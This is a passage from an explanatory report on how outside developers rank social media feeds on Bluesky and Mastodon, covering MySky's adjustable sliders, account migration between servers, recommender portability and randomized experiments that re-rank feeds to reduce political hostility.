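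The tests of For You compare its versions with one another, so they don't show whether it leaves people better off than a different feed or none would. For You predicts what people will like from what they have liked before, and Kleinberg and colleagues warned that outsiders who rank by behavior will repeat the owner's mistakes. A like is at least a deliberate act, so it is harder to confuse with compulsive watching.

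### MySky and its sliders

For You makes nearly all the choices for its readers, while MySky, a Bluesky feed by Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, lets readers make many of them. The project renamed the feed from GreenEarth in August 2026 because people thought it was about climate change (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). By then it had more than 60,000 daily users.

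Like X's "For You" feed, MySky gathers a pool of candidate posts, scores them and then adjusts their order. But MySky has a settings panel that shows these stages and lets users change them, which X's feed does not. The table lists the settings shown in the screenshots in DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026).

| Stage | Control | Setting shown |
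|---|---|---|
| Sources | How far back to look | 7 days |
| Sources | Posts from accounts the reader follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics she has liked before | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts from the whole network | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversification | Penalty for repeated authors | Button |
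| Diversification | Penalty for repeated topics | Button |

The four source percentages add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. Someone who wants to keep up with friends can raise the first, and someone who follows few accounts can rely more on popular posts. These sliders change the candidate pool, which the scoring formula cannot do.

The ranking stage combines two main scores. The first is the predicted chance that the reader will like, share or comment on a post. It comes from a pair of neural networks, one for the reader and one for the post, much like the pair X uses to find posts from strangers. The second score measures how constructive the post is, and it builds on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise this score,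 while generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. An angry post can still score well if it helps people understand a disagreement.

Two posts with hypothetical scores give a simplified example of what the sliders do. Post A, which mocks a politician, scores 0.8 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive. Post B, a nurse's account of a dispute over hospital staffing, scores 0.5 for engaging and 0.7 for constructive.

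With both sliders at 0.5, the nurse's post wins:

- A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50
- B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60

If the reader moves engaging to 0.8 and constructive to 0.2, the mockery wins:

- A: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54

X's weight changes in November could reverse the order of two posts in the same way, but the company made those changes. On MySky, readers change the weights themselves, and a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and why it ranked where it did. Meta's "Your Algorithm" tools let users change the topics in their recommendations, but not how much weight the ranking gives a predicted reply.

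Few readers are likely to move the sliders much, judging by how people use settings on other services. For everyone else, Stray and DiResta's defaults decide how much weight a constructive post gets, and the classifiers decide which posts count as constructive. A classifier may well misjudge sarcasm, dialect or justified anger. DiResta and Kramer accept that default settings are powerful and argue that no algorithm is free of values. So other people still control a MySky reader's ranking, but they show her their choices, let her overrule them, and have no advertising to sell against her time.

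Other developers can also change how MySky ranks posts, because its code is open source. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) invites people to "steal our algorithm". Somebody who finds the constructiveness score patronizing can copy MySky, remove the score and publish the result as a new feed. A user who finds X's formula patronizing can read much of it but can't offer an alternative inside X's app.

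Good ranking can be expensive even when access is free. AT Protocol's *MySky*, a guest post by Stray, puts the cost of running the whole MySky system at thousands of dollars a month, because the system has to read, analyze and index every post as it arrives. For You takes far less computing because it mostly uses data on who liked what. Even $6,000 a month would be only 10 cents for each of MySky's daily users, but a student or a small charity probably couldn't pay it. The project therefore offers an API that lets other developers request posts and scores from MySky's servers and do the rest themselves. This makes an advanced feed much easier to build, but the feed then depends on MySky.

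### Feeds for one person

An outside ranker on an open network doesn't need an audience. *A Bluesky feed for one* (Wiggins, 2026) describes a ranking model whose only user is Adam Wiggins, a software developer. He wanted posts about interface design, programming tools and oddities such as solar panels, with almost no politics or food. He found that Bluesky's feed of followed accounts went stale quickly, Discover showed too many popular posts, and For You was better but still not right.

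Wiggins's feed chooses from posts by the 180 accounts Wiggins follows and posts those accounts have liked or shared. A language model turns the text of each post into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the software adds 19 other facts about the post. A simple statistical model then estimates the chance that Wiggins will react to it. This model is a weighted sum, like the formulas of X and MySky, but software fitted its weights to Wiggins's past choices alone.

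The training data came from two months of Wiggins's own public activity, mostly likes, which gave 353 examples of posts that had interested him. The model also needed examples of posts that hadn't, and he had to guess at these because Bluesky publishes no record of what people saw and ignored. He chose 624 posts from accounts he followed, all published within ten minutes of something he had reacted to, assuming he had probably seen them too. Once the feed was running, his server could record which posts it had sent him, which made the guesswork less important.

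The feed showed Wiggins an article about photographs from the Artemis moon mission. He didn't follow its author, but many people in his network had liked it. His use of Bluesky tripled in a month. This doesn't prove that he benefited, but he chose the goal and the data himself, and he reports finding thoughtful posts from his professional community.

Building a recommender also changed Wiggins's view of the big platforms. He had found it odd that X and YouTube give so little weight to the accounts people follow, but he concluded that what people do is a better guide than a list of follows they rarely update. He also noticed that many of his likes were polite gestures to friends, which skewed the model, so he now likes posts partly to train it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues found the same strategic behavior among users of their music player. Wiggins still needs to do this with an algorithm he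 owns, although he knows exactly how his clicks affect it.

Few people can write such a program. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze let users build feeds from filters and keywords without writing code, but Wiggins had found it too much work to keep the filters up to date. Language models offer an easier way. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that builds a Bluesky feed from an ordinary description. It works in four stages:

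1. **Planning.** A language model reads the description and suggests sources, along with rules for what to include and leave out.
2. **Sourcing.** The system collects posts from the chosen accounts, lists, hashtags, searches and existing feeds.
3. **Curating.** A language model scores each post against the user's rules.
4. **Ranking.** The system sorts the posts by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity that the user sets.

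*What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and news of the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political. "Funny" and "distressing" are almost impossible to express as keywords. Bonsai would suggest accounts and hashtags, which users could edit before moving on, and they could return to any stage later. Instagram's tool accepts similar requests, but its users can't see or edit the steps between the request and the feed.

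Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. Most enjoyed it, and they found new posts and filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones. They could also ask for things their clicks would not have revealed, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a better ranker needs this kind of information. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. Because they had said exactly what they wanted, they expected the feed to match it closely, and they wanted to see why a post had appeared. Some feedback favored combining stated wishes with predicted engagement. Fifteen volunteers on a network that attracts enthusiasts can't show how ordinary users, who may be much less patient, would react.

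Bluesky has moved in the same direction. In March 2026 it unveiled Attie, a separate app that uses Anthropic's Claude to build feeds from requests in ordinary language. Jay Graber stepped down as Bluesky's chief executive to work on it, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Attie was open only to invited users at first. It uses the same protocol as Bonsai, the researchers' tool, so both can work with the same public posts.

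### What outsiders still lack

Outsiders mainly lack a record of which posts people see and pass over. Suppose two posts each have 30 likes, but 300 people saw the first and 3,000 saw the second. Then 10% of viewers liked the first and only 1% liked the second. The first is probably much better, but an outsider who sees only public likes can't distinguish them. The company that runs the app can count the views and would rank the first post higher.

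Outsiders can recover some of this information. A feed server can record which posts it sends, and an optional part of the protocol lets apps tell the server about likes, shares and other reactions. For You's logs and Wiggins's later training data both come from such records. These records cover only the developer's own feed, so a new feed starts with none, and even a popular one has no record of what its readers skipped elsewhere in the app. Readers also don't see every post they are sent. If the server sends 50 posts and the reader stops after ten, the other 40 will look like rejections unless the app reports how far she got.

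The gap matters most for people who read without reacting. The For You feed can't match them with people who share their taste, because they have never liked anything. TikTok and X can still use how long they watch or what they open. Graze, whose software also personalizes feeds from likes, starts new users on a mixture of popular, trending and exploratory posts, and reaches about 80% personalized posts once they have liked a few dozen. Someone who never likes a post would presumably keep getting the mixture.

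It isn't obvious how much data on viewing time and skips would improve the feeds. Viewing time is the signal most likely to make a ranker mistake a post people view compulsively for a good one, so a ranker without it avoids one kind of mistake. Skips seem more useful because they help a ranker learn what to leave out, which it can't learn from likes alone.

Bluesky could publish the number of views for each post, which would be enough to tell the two posts with 30 likes apart. It could also let a reader send her own viewing history to a feed she trusts. Neither would give outsiders as much data as the company has, but both would narrow the gap without making public what any one person reads. Publishing everyone's viewing history the way Bluesky publishes likes would be a bad solution, because people know their likes are public and can choose not to give them, but they can't use a feed without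 looking at it.

Outsiders also don't control the app where most readers see their feeds. Each time someone loads a custom feed in Bluesky's app, Bluesky's servers have to contact the feed and fill in the posts. The company can leave out posts it has removed from its service, and it decides which feed new users see first. Developers can build other apps on the same protocol, and *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a set of independently run feeds for astronomers, points out that anyone may host any component. But as long as most people use Bluesky's app, For You and MySky need the company to keep cooperating.

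## Federation and the ability to leave

Tweetbot shut down in 2023 after Twitter, the only supplier of tweets, cut it off. Its makers then built a similar app, Ivory, for Mastodon, a network of thousands of separately run servers where no single company could do the same. For You, the Bluesky feed that runs on a home computer, would be in a stronger position than Tweetbot if Bluesky tried to cut it off, though how much stronger depends on who else runs parts of the network and how easily users can move.

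### What a protocol adds to an API

An API gives outsiders access to one organization's service, and that organization can withdraw the access. With an open protocol, several independent services follow the same published rules, so if one provider refuses a developer or shuts down, the others can keep operating. If an email provider closes, for example, its users can open accounts elsewhere and write to the same people, although they lose their old addresses.

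An API with few restrictions can look like an open protocol for years, but its owner can still close it. Mike Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, wrote in Techdirt that Twitter began by working much like an open protocol and encouraged outside developers, but a single company controlled it and closed it under commercial pressure. In September 2026 he reported that X had shut down access for Nitter and Xcancel, two sites that let people read tweets without using X.

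Published rules don't help much if only one company follows them. Outsiders are protected from being refused access only if someone else runs working servers and users can move their accounts there. Mastodon and Bluesky handle this very differently.

### How a post travels on Mastodon

Mastodon's servers communicate through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2018. Other software, such as Pixelfed for photographs and PeerTube for video, uses it too, and people call the combined network the fediverse. FediDB's *Fediverse Software* counted 41,100 fediverse servers in October 2026, and 8,699 of them ran Mastodon.

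Suppose Ana has an account on one server, and 500 people on 60 other servers follow her. When she posts, her server keeps the original and sends a copy to each of the 60. Ben follows her from one of those servers, which adds its copy to his home feed, where the newest posts appear first. If Ben likes the post, his server notifies Ana's. Her server therefore has the most complete record of who reacted, and other servers may show a lower count.

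No Mastodon server receives every post. The network's 672,000 monthly users are spread over 8,699 servers, an average of 77 each. If each user on an average server followed 100 people and no two followed the same person, the server would regularly receive posts from 7,700 accounts, about 1% of the active ones. That is enough for a decent ranking of posts from people a user already follows, but a poor base for finding strangers or learning from people with similar tastes.

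Mastodon users can hide posts with filters, follow hashtags, and pick a server whose rules they like. Each server's administrators can block other servers. An app can reorder a user's home feed, because Mastodon lets outside apps read it with the user's permission. But Mastodon has no shared catalog where a developer can publish a ranking for everyone, and no single stream of posts to build one from, so a developer would have to gather posts from thousands of servers. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) points out that no company can shut off access to all of Mastodon, but some servers forbid data mining without consent.

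Bluesky gives up this local control in return for a complete view of the network. Relay services assemble the public stream that custom feeds read. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that this stream lets researchers observe the whole network, not only the data from their own experiment.

### Threads' partial connection

Meta's Threads is by far the largest service that uses ActivityPub, with more than 147 million daily users by October 2026 (Rojas 2026, *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months*). Meta began connecting it in 2024, but only in part. A Threads user has to turn on sharing before people on Mastodon can follow her. In 2025, Threads began showing posts from other servers, but in a separate feed outside its main recommendations. Some Threads accounts also reach Bluesky through software that links the two protocols (blue.mackuba.eu).

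Threads' federation with Mastodon lets a Mastodon user read a friend on Threads without a Meta account, which weakens the network effect that keeps people on one service. It does little for outside ranking, because developers can't get a full stream of Threads posts and nobody outside Meta can put a feed in the Threads app. Meta could also end the connection at any time, and almost all Threads users would notice no difference. For an outside developer, the connection is therefore more like an API that Meta controls than an open protocol.

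### Moving an account

A user may want to leave a server because she dislikes its rules or because it is unreliable. Volunteers run most fediverse servers. Hof (2026) reports in *Fediverse Report* that a flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, forced many of them to make urgent repairs in October 2026, and that Bonn.social shut down temporarily.

To move to another Mastodon server, a user opens an account there and names the old account as its alias, which proves that she controls both. She then starts the move from the old account. Her old server notifies her followers' servers, which switch her followers to the new account if their software supports this. According to Mastodon's guide *迁移或删除帐户*, she can't reverse the switch and must wait a long time before moving again.

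A user who moves to another Mastodon server leaves her posts behind. She can download an archive of them, but Mastodon cannot import it. She can transfer her lists of follows, mutes and blocks as files. Filters and followed hashtags don't transfer, so Fedi.Tips' *Transferring your Mastodon account to another server* advises people to write them down before moving.

A user can redirect her followers to a new account only while her old server is still running. Mastodon's *How to migrate from one server to another* (2019) told people to download a backup before they moved, and mentioned KNZK, a server that was shutting down at the time.

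Bluesky accounts move more completely because a follow points to an account's permanent ID and not to an address on a server. The engineer who wrote bnewbold.net's *Migrating PDS Account with `goat`* lists four steps:

1. The user creates an inactive account with the new host.
2. Software copies her posts, media and private preferences to it.
3. She updates the public directory that records which host holds each ID.
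4. She activates the new account and deactivates the old one.

Her followers and their servers don't have to do anything. The post called the process "still a bit scary and developer-oriented", but hosts have since built tools for it. Eurosky, a Dutch non-profit project, now offers to move Bluesky accounts through its website.

| | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Move if their software supports it | Stay attached |
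| Posts and media | Stay on the old server | Move |
| Accounts she follows | Move as a file she exports and imports | Move |
| Address | Changes | Changes its ending, unless she uses her own domain |
| Old host's help | Needed | Needed, unless she has her own key and a backup |

The key in the last row is the weak point, because changing the directory entry requires a cryptographic signature and the host normally holds the key for it. jola.dev's *Taking control of your atproto account* explains that a user can register a key of her own, which lets her move even if her host deletes her account or refuses to help. She also needs a copy of her data, and AT Protocol's *Account recovery* recommends exporting one regularly. Few people are likely to register a key or export their data before they need to.

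### Why Mastodon stayed small

One explanation for Mastodon's limited growth is that it has no recommender. New users who follow nobody see an empty home feed and have to find people to follow. Another is that Mastodon is harder to join. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) finds that Bluesky is easier for newcomers, with a layout almost identical to X's, no technical jargon and a list of suggested accounts. The guide also rates Bluesky higher for discovering posts, because users can create and choose feeds.

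The missing recommender probably isn't the main reason Mastodon lost users, because Bluesky has its own feeds and tens of thousands of custom ones, and it shrank too. Both networks grew when people left Twitter and declined afterward. Mastodon reported about 2.5 million monthly users in December 2022 and had 672,000 in October 2026, a fall of 73%. Bluesky's mobile app fell 52%, from 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 to 10.7 million in the spring of 2026, according to estimates in *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026). Lagidze suspects that people on Bluesky don't disagree enough to keep things interesting.

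Bluesky is still about 16 times as large as Mastodon. Its recommenders may well be part of the reason, but its easier sign-up could be too, and these totals can't separate the two. Threads has 147 million daily users, about 49 times the 3 million who opened Bluesky's mobile app on an average day in July. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) quotes that figure and warns about the reliability of such estimates. Threads and Bluesky both have recommenders, so something else has to explain this larger gap. Threads let Instagram's users join with their existing accounts and follow the same people at once, which no independent network could offer.

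*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) also suggests that finding familiar people matters. Among academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky, those who rebuilt their list of follows on the first day stayed longer and posted more. Keener users probably do all three, so the early follows may not have caused the longer stays or the extra posts. Academics are also unusually easy to find because they use their real names. Still, the result supports portability. If people could bring their connections with them, the network effect would protect a dominant service less than economists usually assume.

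### How much of Bluesky the company runs

Bluesky's company stores nearly all of the network's active accounts. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week, Nov 9* (2026) lists the main independent hosts:

| Host | Accounts | Active on 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgy Fed, which copies fediverse accounts | 97,090 | 8,015 |
| W | 53,175 | 857 |
| Blacksky | 42,637 | 2,438 |
| Eurosky | 40,302 | 9,701 |
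| Northsky | 1,839 | 1,328 |

Together these independent hosts had about 22,300 active accounts that day. The whole network had about 1.1 million on 24 October, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers, Oct 24, 2026*, so these hosts had about 2%, or 1.3% without the copies from the fediverse. The count omits some smaller hosts, but the company's share must be well over 95%. About 3% of new accounts in mid-November started with an independent host.

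Few people have used their ability to leave. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* counted 21,853 accounts that had moved off Bluesky's servers by early September 2026, two-thirds of them to Eurosky. About 69 million accounts had ever been registered on Bluesky's servers, though many were dormant or fake.

Independent operators have built much more than these numbers reflect. Using Bluesky without the company takes four things: a host for the account, a relay, an "appview" (the server that assembles feeds, replies and like counts) and an app. In 2025 the newsletter *Bluesky Report* described the first people to use independent versions of all four. A change to the protocol had just made relays much cheaper to run, because they no longer had to store the whole network's data. *ATmosphere Report* mentioned a developer who ran one on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

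By October 2026, Eurosky's *The social internet, rebuilt in Europe* listed a working host, relay and appview, plus mu, an app Eurosky launched in June. Blacksky, which began as a set of feeds for Black users, runs a host, a relay and a moderation service. Its *List of our services* says its web app shows Blacksky's own feeds by default. Donations from its community largely pay for the relay. Blacksky told New Public, a group that studies online public spaces, that more than two million people use its feeds and moderation. That is about 50 times the number of accounts it hosts, so people seem far more willing to change who filters the posts they see than who stores their account.

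Christine Lemmer-Webber, who worked on ActivityPub, concluded in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024) that Bluesky distributes power much less than the fediverse does. Much of the independent infrastructure came later, but the central objection still holds for the identity directory, which Bluesky runs and plans to transfer to an independent organization. Eurosky keeps a copy, which would preserve the records but wouldn't give anyone else the authority to change them.

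Bluesky's defenders aim for "credible exit", meaning that users could leave if they had to, even if few do. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* argues that if the company became an adversary, users could move to new hosts and carry on in a clone of the app.

If Bluesky removed custom feeds from its app, spacecowboy could still read the stream from an independent relay and offer the For You feed in another app. Readers would have to switch apps but could keep their accounts. If Bluesky also stopped outside relays from copying its servers, For You would lose nearly all new posts and likes until users moved to other servers. Users without their own keys would need Bluesky's help to move, so leaving would be harder if the company stopped cooperating.

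Backups reduce the risk that users lose their posts when they leave a host. In March 2026, Bluesky funded a project to keep a public copy of all the network's public data, so users could recover their posts from somewhere other than their old host (fig, 2026, *Introducing Hubble*). Without such a copy, the recovered history could be incomplete, because *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) notes that the protocol doesn't guarantee a full archive.

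Neither network controls the app stores. In November 2026 the Mastodon app Fedilab left Google's store over a new developer verification policy, and a couple of thousand users had to be persuaded to install it from elsewhere (Hof, December 2026 report).

### Should a user's click history move too?

A ranker also holds a record of what each user has clicked, and it isn't obvious what should happen to that record when she chooses a different ranker. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, where "profile" means a click history, not a social media account.

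Buhayh and colleagues simulated users from real data about films, books and video games. Each user preferred certain genres and started with a general recommender. A second recommender offered only one niche genre: romance films, fantasy and paranormal books, or platform games. Users saw five recommendations a day for 30 days. After the first six days, they could switch if their recommendations suited them badly and the other recommender looked better. The researchers ran the simulation with three common ranking methods under four rules about the click history, and measured how well recommendations matched each user's preferences in the second half of the run.

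The table averages their results over the nine combinations of dataset and ranking method. Each figure is the change from a world with only the general recommender.

| Rule | History moves with the user? | Old recommender keeps it? | Niche users | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | No | Yes | +40% | −1% |
| Cold start | No | No | +42% | −5% |
| User ownership | Yes | No | +13% | −4% |
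| Universal profile | Yes | Yes | +12% | −4% |

Having a choice of recommender helped niche users under every rule, and they gained in 35 of the 36 cases. Surprisingly, they gained most under the exclusive rules, where their history did not move with them between recommenders. Part of the difference comes from one extreme case, in which platform-game fans gained 192%, but without it the gains under the exclusive rules are still about twice as large.

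Buhayh and colleagues think the cause is noise from curious users with mainstream tastes, who try the niche recommender and bring long histories unrelated to the niche. The recommender learns from those histories and becomes less specialized. The rule made little difference in the book data, where niche and mainstream readers have similar tastes.

Among players, the gains went to platform-game fans, who were 321 of the 16,160 simulated players. In their best case, each gained 0.199 on the study's scale, about 64 points in total, while the other 15,839 players lost about 0.006 each, or roughly 95 points in total. Makers of niche products usually gained as well, except in books, and makers of mainstream products nearly always lost some clicks. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much weight to give people with unusual tastes.

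In the simulation, the universal profile was one of the two weaker rules for niche users. This seems to conflict with For You, which works from its first day because everyone's likes are public on Bluesky, the platform closest to a universal profile. But For You chooses which likes to learn from, giving the most weight to people who share many likes with the reader, while the simulated niche recommender learned from every history it received. Buhayh and colleagues draw the same practical lesson, that users should be free to move their data and recommenders should be selective about what they use.

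Both recommenders in the simulation could draw on the same catalog of films, books or games, so the simulation didn't test what happens when an outside recommender can't get a social network's posts. Its results do suggest that developers can offer alternatives without waiting for platforms to hand over click histories.

### Public data, deletion and moderation

The openness that lets anyone build a feed also lets anyone collect what people post. In *Announcing eurosky.social accounts*, Eurosky tells its users to treat everything in their accounts as public and says work on private data is under way. On Mastodon, users can limit a post to their followers, although they have to trust the followers' servers with it. So Mastodon protects personal posts better, for some of the same reasons that its posts are harder to rank.

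Deleting a post everywhere on Mastodon or Bluesky depends on the cooperation of other operators. When a Mastodon user deletes a post, her server asks the others to delete their copies. On Bluesky, the user's host announces the change, relays pass it on, and other services "should" act on it, according to AT Protocol's *Account lifecycles*. A careless or malicious operator can ignore the request. Complete public copies make deletion harder, because a backup that lets a user recover her account from a hostile host may also preserve a post she regrets. Posts on closed platforms can also survive deletion, since anyone can take a screenshot, but those platforms don't give strangers a live stream of posts.

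Moderation is also harder when nobody is in charge of the whole network. A Mastodon server can ban an abuser, who may then open an account on another one. Administrators can block that server, but this also cuts off its innocent users. In October, attackers took over many accounts on the TechHub server and used them to send spam. The accounts belonged to legitimate users, so the volunteers who run the server couldn't simply ban them all.

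Bluesky separates storing a post from deciding who sees it. The company can hide a post in its own app, but it can't remove the post from a server it doesn't run, and another app may still show it. Users can add moderation services such as Blacksky's, which label posts so that apps can hide them. Labeling works well for insults and spam, on which communities reasonably differ, but less well for threats or illegal images, because a victim needs the post removed everywhere.

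Lawmakers may find it hard to assign responsibility in a federated network. Hof argues that the EU KIDS Act, a proposed European law on protecting children, assumes that one company controls a network's storage, sign-up, apps and ranking. Fediverse servers, he argues, couldn't comply with it. If Hof is right, rules written with Meta in mind could force some alternatives to Meta to close.

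## What experiments show about changing the ranking

Open networks let outsiders offer a different ranking, but this helps users only if the ranking affects them. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing what they saw, how much they used the service and how they felt. Most of the experiments took place around American elections, so they measured hostility between Democrats and Republicans more carefully than whether people were glad they had read their feeds.

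### Three feeds on Bluesky

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) is the most tightly controlled test. The researchers assigned each of 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. *Nature* published the results in May 2026 as a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the experiment began, which makes it harder for researchers to bury unwanted results.

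The chronological feed showed the newest posts first. The engagement feed ranked posts by how likely the reader was to react, to imitate X and Facebook. The "diversified extremity" feed also used predicted engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they were toxic (rude enough to drive people out of a discussion) or came from people who post very often, and it ranked constructive ones higher.

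The adjustment didn't have to be large. In a pilot with simulated feeds, the researchers used this formula:

Score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

The logarithm keeps very popular posts from dominating the ranking. A post that the classifier rates as toxic and not at all constructive keeps 96.5% of its score, so it needs about 130 likes to rank level with a purely constructive post that has 100. When the researchers ranked posts by likes alone, 4.3% of the top 250 were toxic. The formula reduced this to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% among Bluesky posts in general.

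In the experiment, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterward, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% figure is probably for outrage. The diversified feed showed less toxic, moralized and political content than the engagement feed in both periods.

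Part of the gap between the chronological and engagement feeds comes from the candidate pool. The chronological feed drew on a sample of all Bluesky posts, while the engagement and diversified feeds started from posts that were already popular. Posts from outside a reader's network were also more likely to be toxic than posts from inside it (15.8% versus 10.0% at the peak). Comparing the engagement and diversified feeds is a cleaner test of the ranking model because those two feeds drew on the same kind of pool.

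Although the diversified feed promoted constructive posts, its readers saw slightly fewer of them than readers of the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues found two likely causes. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier labeled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed boosted. The people who post most also write more constructive posts and more toxic ones than others do, so ranking their posts lower removed some of both. Any formula that combines several classifiers, as MySky's does, could have the same problem.

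The engagement feed changed readers' beliefs much less than it changed what they saw. Compared with readers of the chronological feed, its readers thought their network was more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. They also thought other users disapproved of toxic political posts more strongly, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. (Northwestern's announcement quotes Brady saying the opposite, but the survey figures support this result.) Brady suspects that people saw toxic posts alongside the fights they started and took the fights as a sign of disapproval.

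People also overestimated how toxic the network was, whichever feed they read. About 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, but before the election, readers of the chronological feed overestimated the share by about 33 percentage points. The other feeds changed that error by less than 4 points. The groups' views on six political issues, including abortion and gun control, differed by at most about one point out of 100, and no difference was statistically significant.

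After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did, which is some evidence that a calmer feed need not be duller. The groups logged in about equally often, but that tells us little, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they engaged with most kinds of divisive posts. Brady and colleagues told *Nature*'s reviewers that this result excludes only very large changes, on the order of a 50–70% fall or a 100–175% rise. Much smaller changes would matter to a company that sells advertising.

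The experiment was also too small to detect realistic effects on political attitudes. A reviewer pointed out that an earlier field experiment with 17,635 people had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, while the original plan could detect only effects of about 0.10 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 11 times as many people as detecting one of 0.10, because the required sample size rises with the inverse square of the effect. The researchers responded by replacing participants' own hostility with perceived hostility as a main outcome.

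### Re-ranking other companies' feeds

Bluesky's users are mostly left-leaning, and the engagement feed in that experiment was the researchers' own imitation. Other teams have used browser extensions to alter people's real feeds on the big commercial platforms.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

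After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In another it added more of them, which raised the number by 23%. The researchers couldn't search X's whole pool for hostile posts to add, so they took them from other participants' feeds, which partly gets around the limit on what an extension can show.

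Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). Either effect could be close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

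People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and less sad while reading, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. The survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in mood. Time on X, likes and reposts didn't change measurably, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. Hostile posts had attracted no more engagement than other political posts, which may be why removing them had so little effect on engagement.

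A week is a short time to live with a new feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. (Stray is also one of the people behind MySky.) A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. Each of the others got one of five rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

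- One raised constructive posts, such as those that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- One raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones.
- One replaced political posts with posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to find valuable.
- One added posts from 95 credible news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

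Taken together, the rankers reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical participant by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. American polarization rises by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues conclude that the rankers undid two and a half years of it. This sounds impressive mainly because polarization rises slowly.

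Only three of the ten main outcomes changed detectably. Even if a treatment does nothing, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one positive result. The polarization result passed only that threshold, so on its own it would be weak evidence. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, so the effect is probably real but very small.

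The other two outcomes were time and user experience. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X had already been doing all it could to hold people's attention, an outside ranker with a different goal should have reduced their time there. The extension measured only desktop use, though, so some of the extra time on X may have moved from phones.

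User experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four survey questions. The news ranker and the stereotype ranker caused most of the drop. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these rankers may have pushed out posts people valued. Most of the rankers were designed to reduce political hostility, which the participants hadn't asked for, so an outsider's recommender, like the platform owner's, can serve goals other than the user's.

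The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without a detectable loss in user experience. The ranker that only raised constructive posts had no significant effect on polarization, although the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish the two. MySky's constructiveness score resembles the first.

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, so authors had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because journalists and politicians would then gain from writing constructive posts. That seems plausible, but some authors would also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as constructive even though they aren't.

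### Chronological and algorithmic feeds

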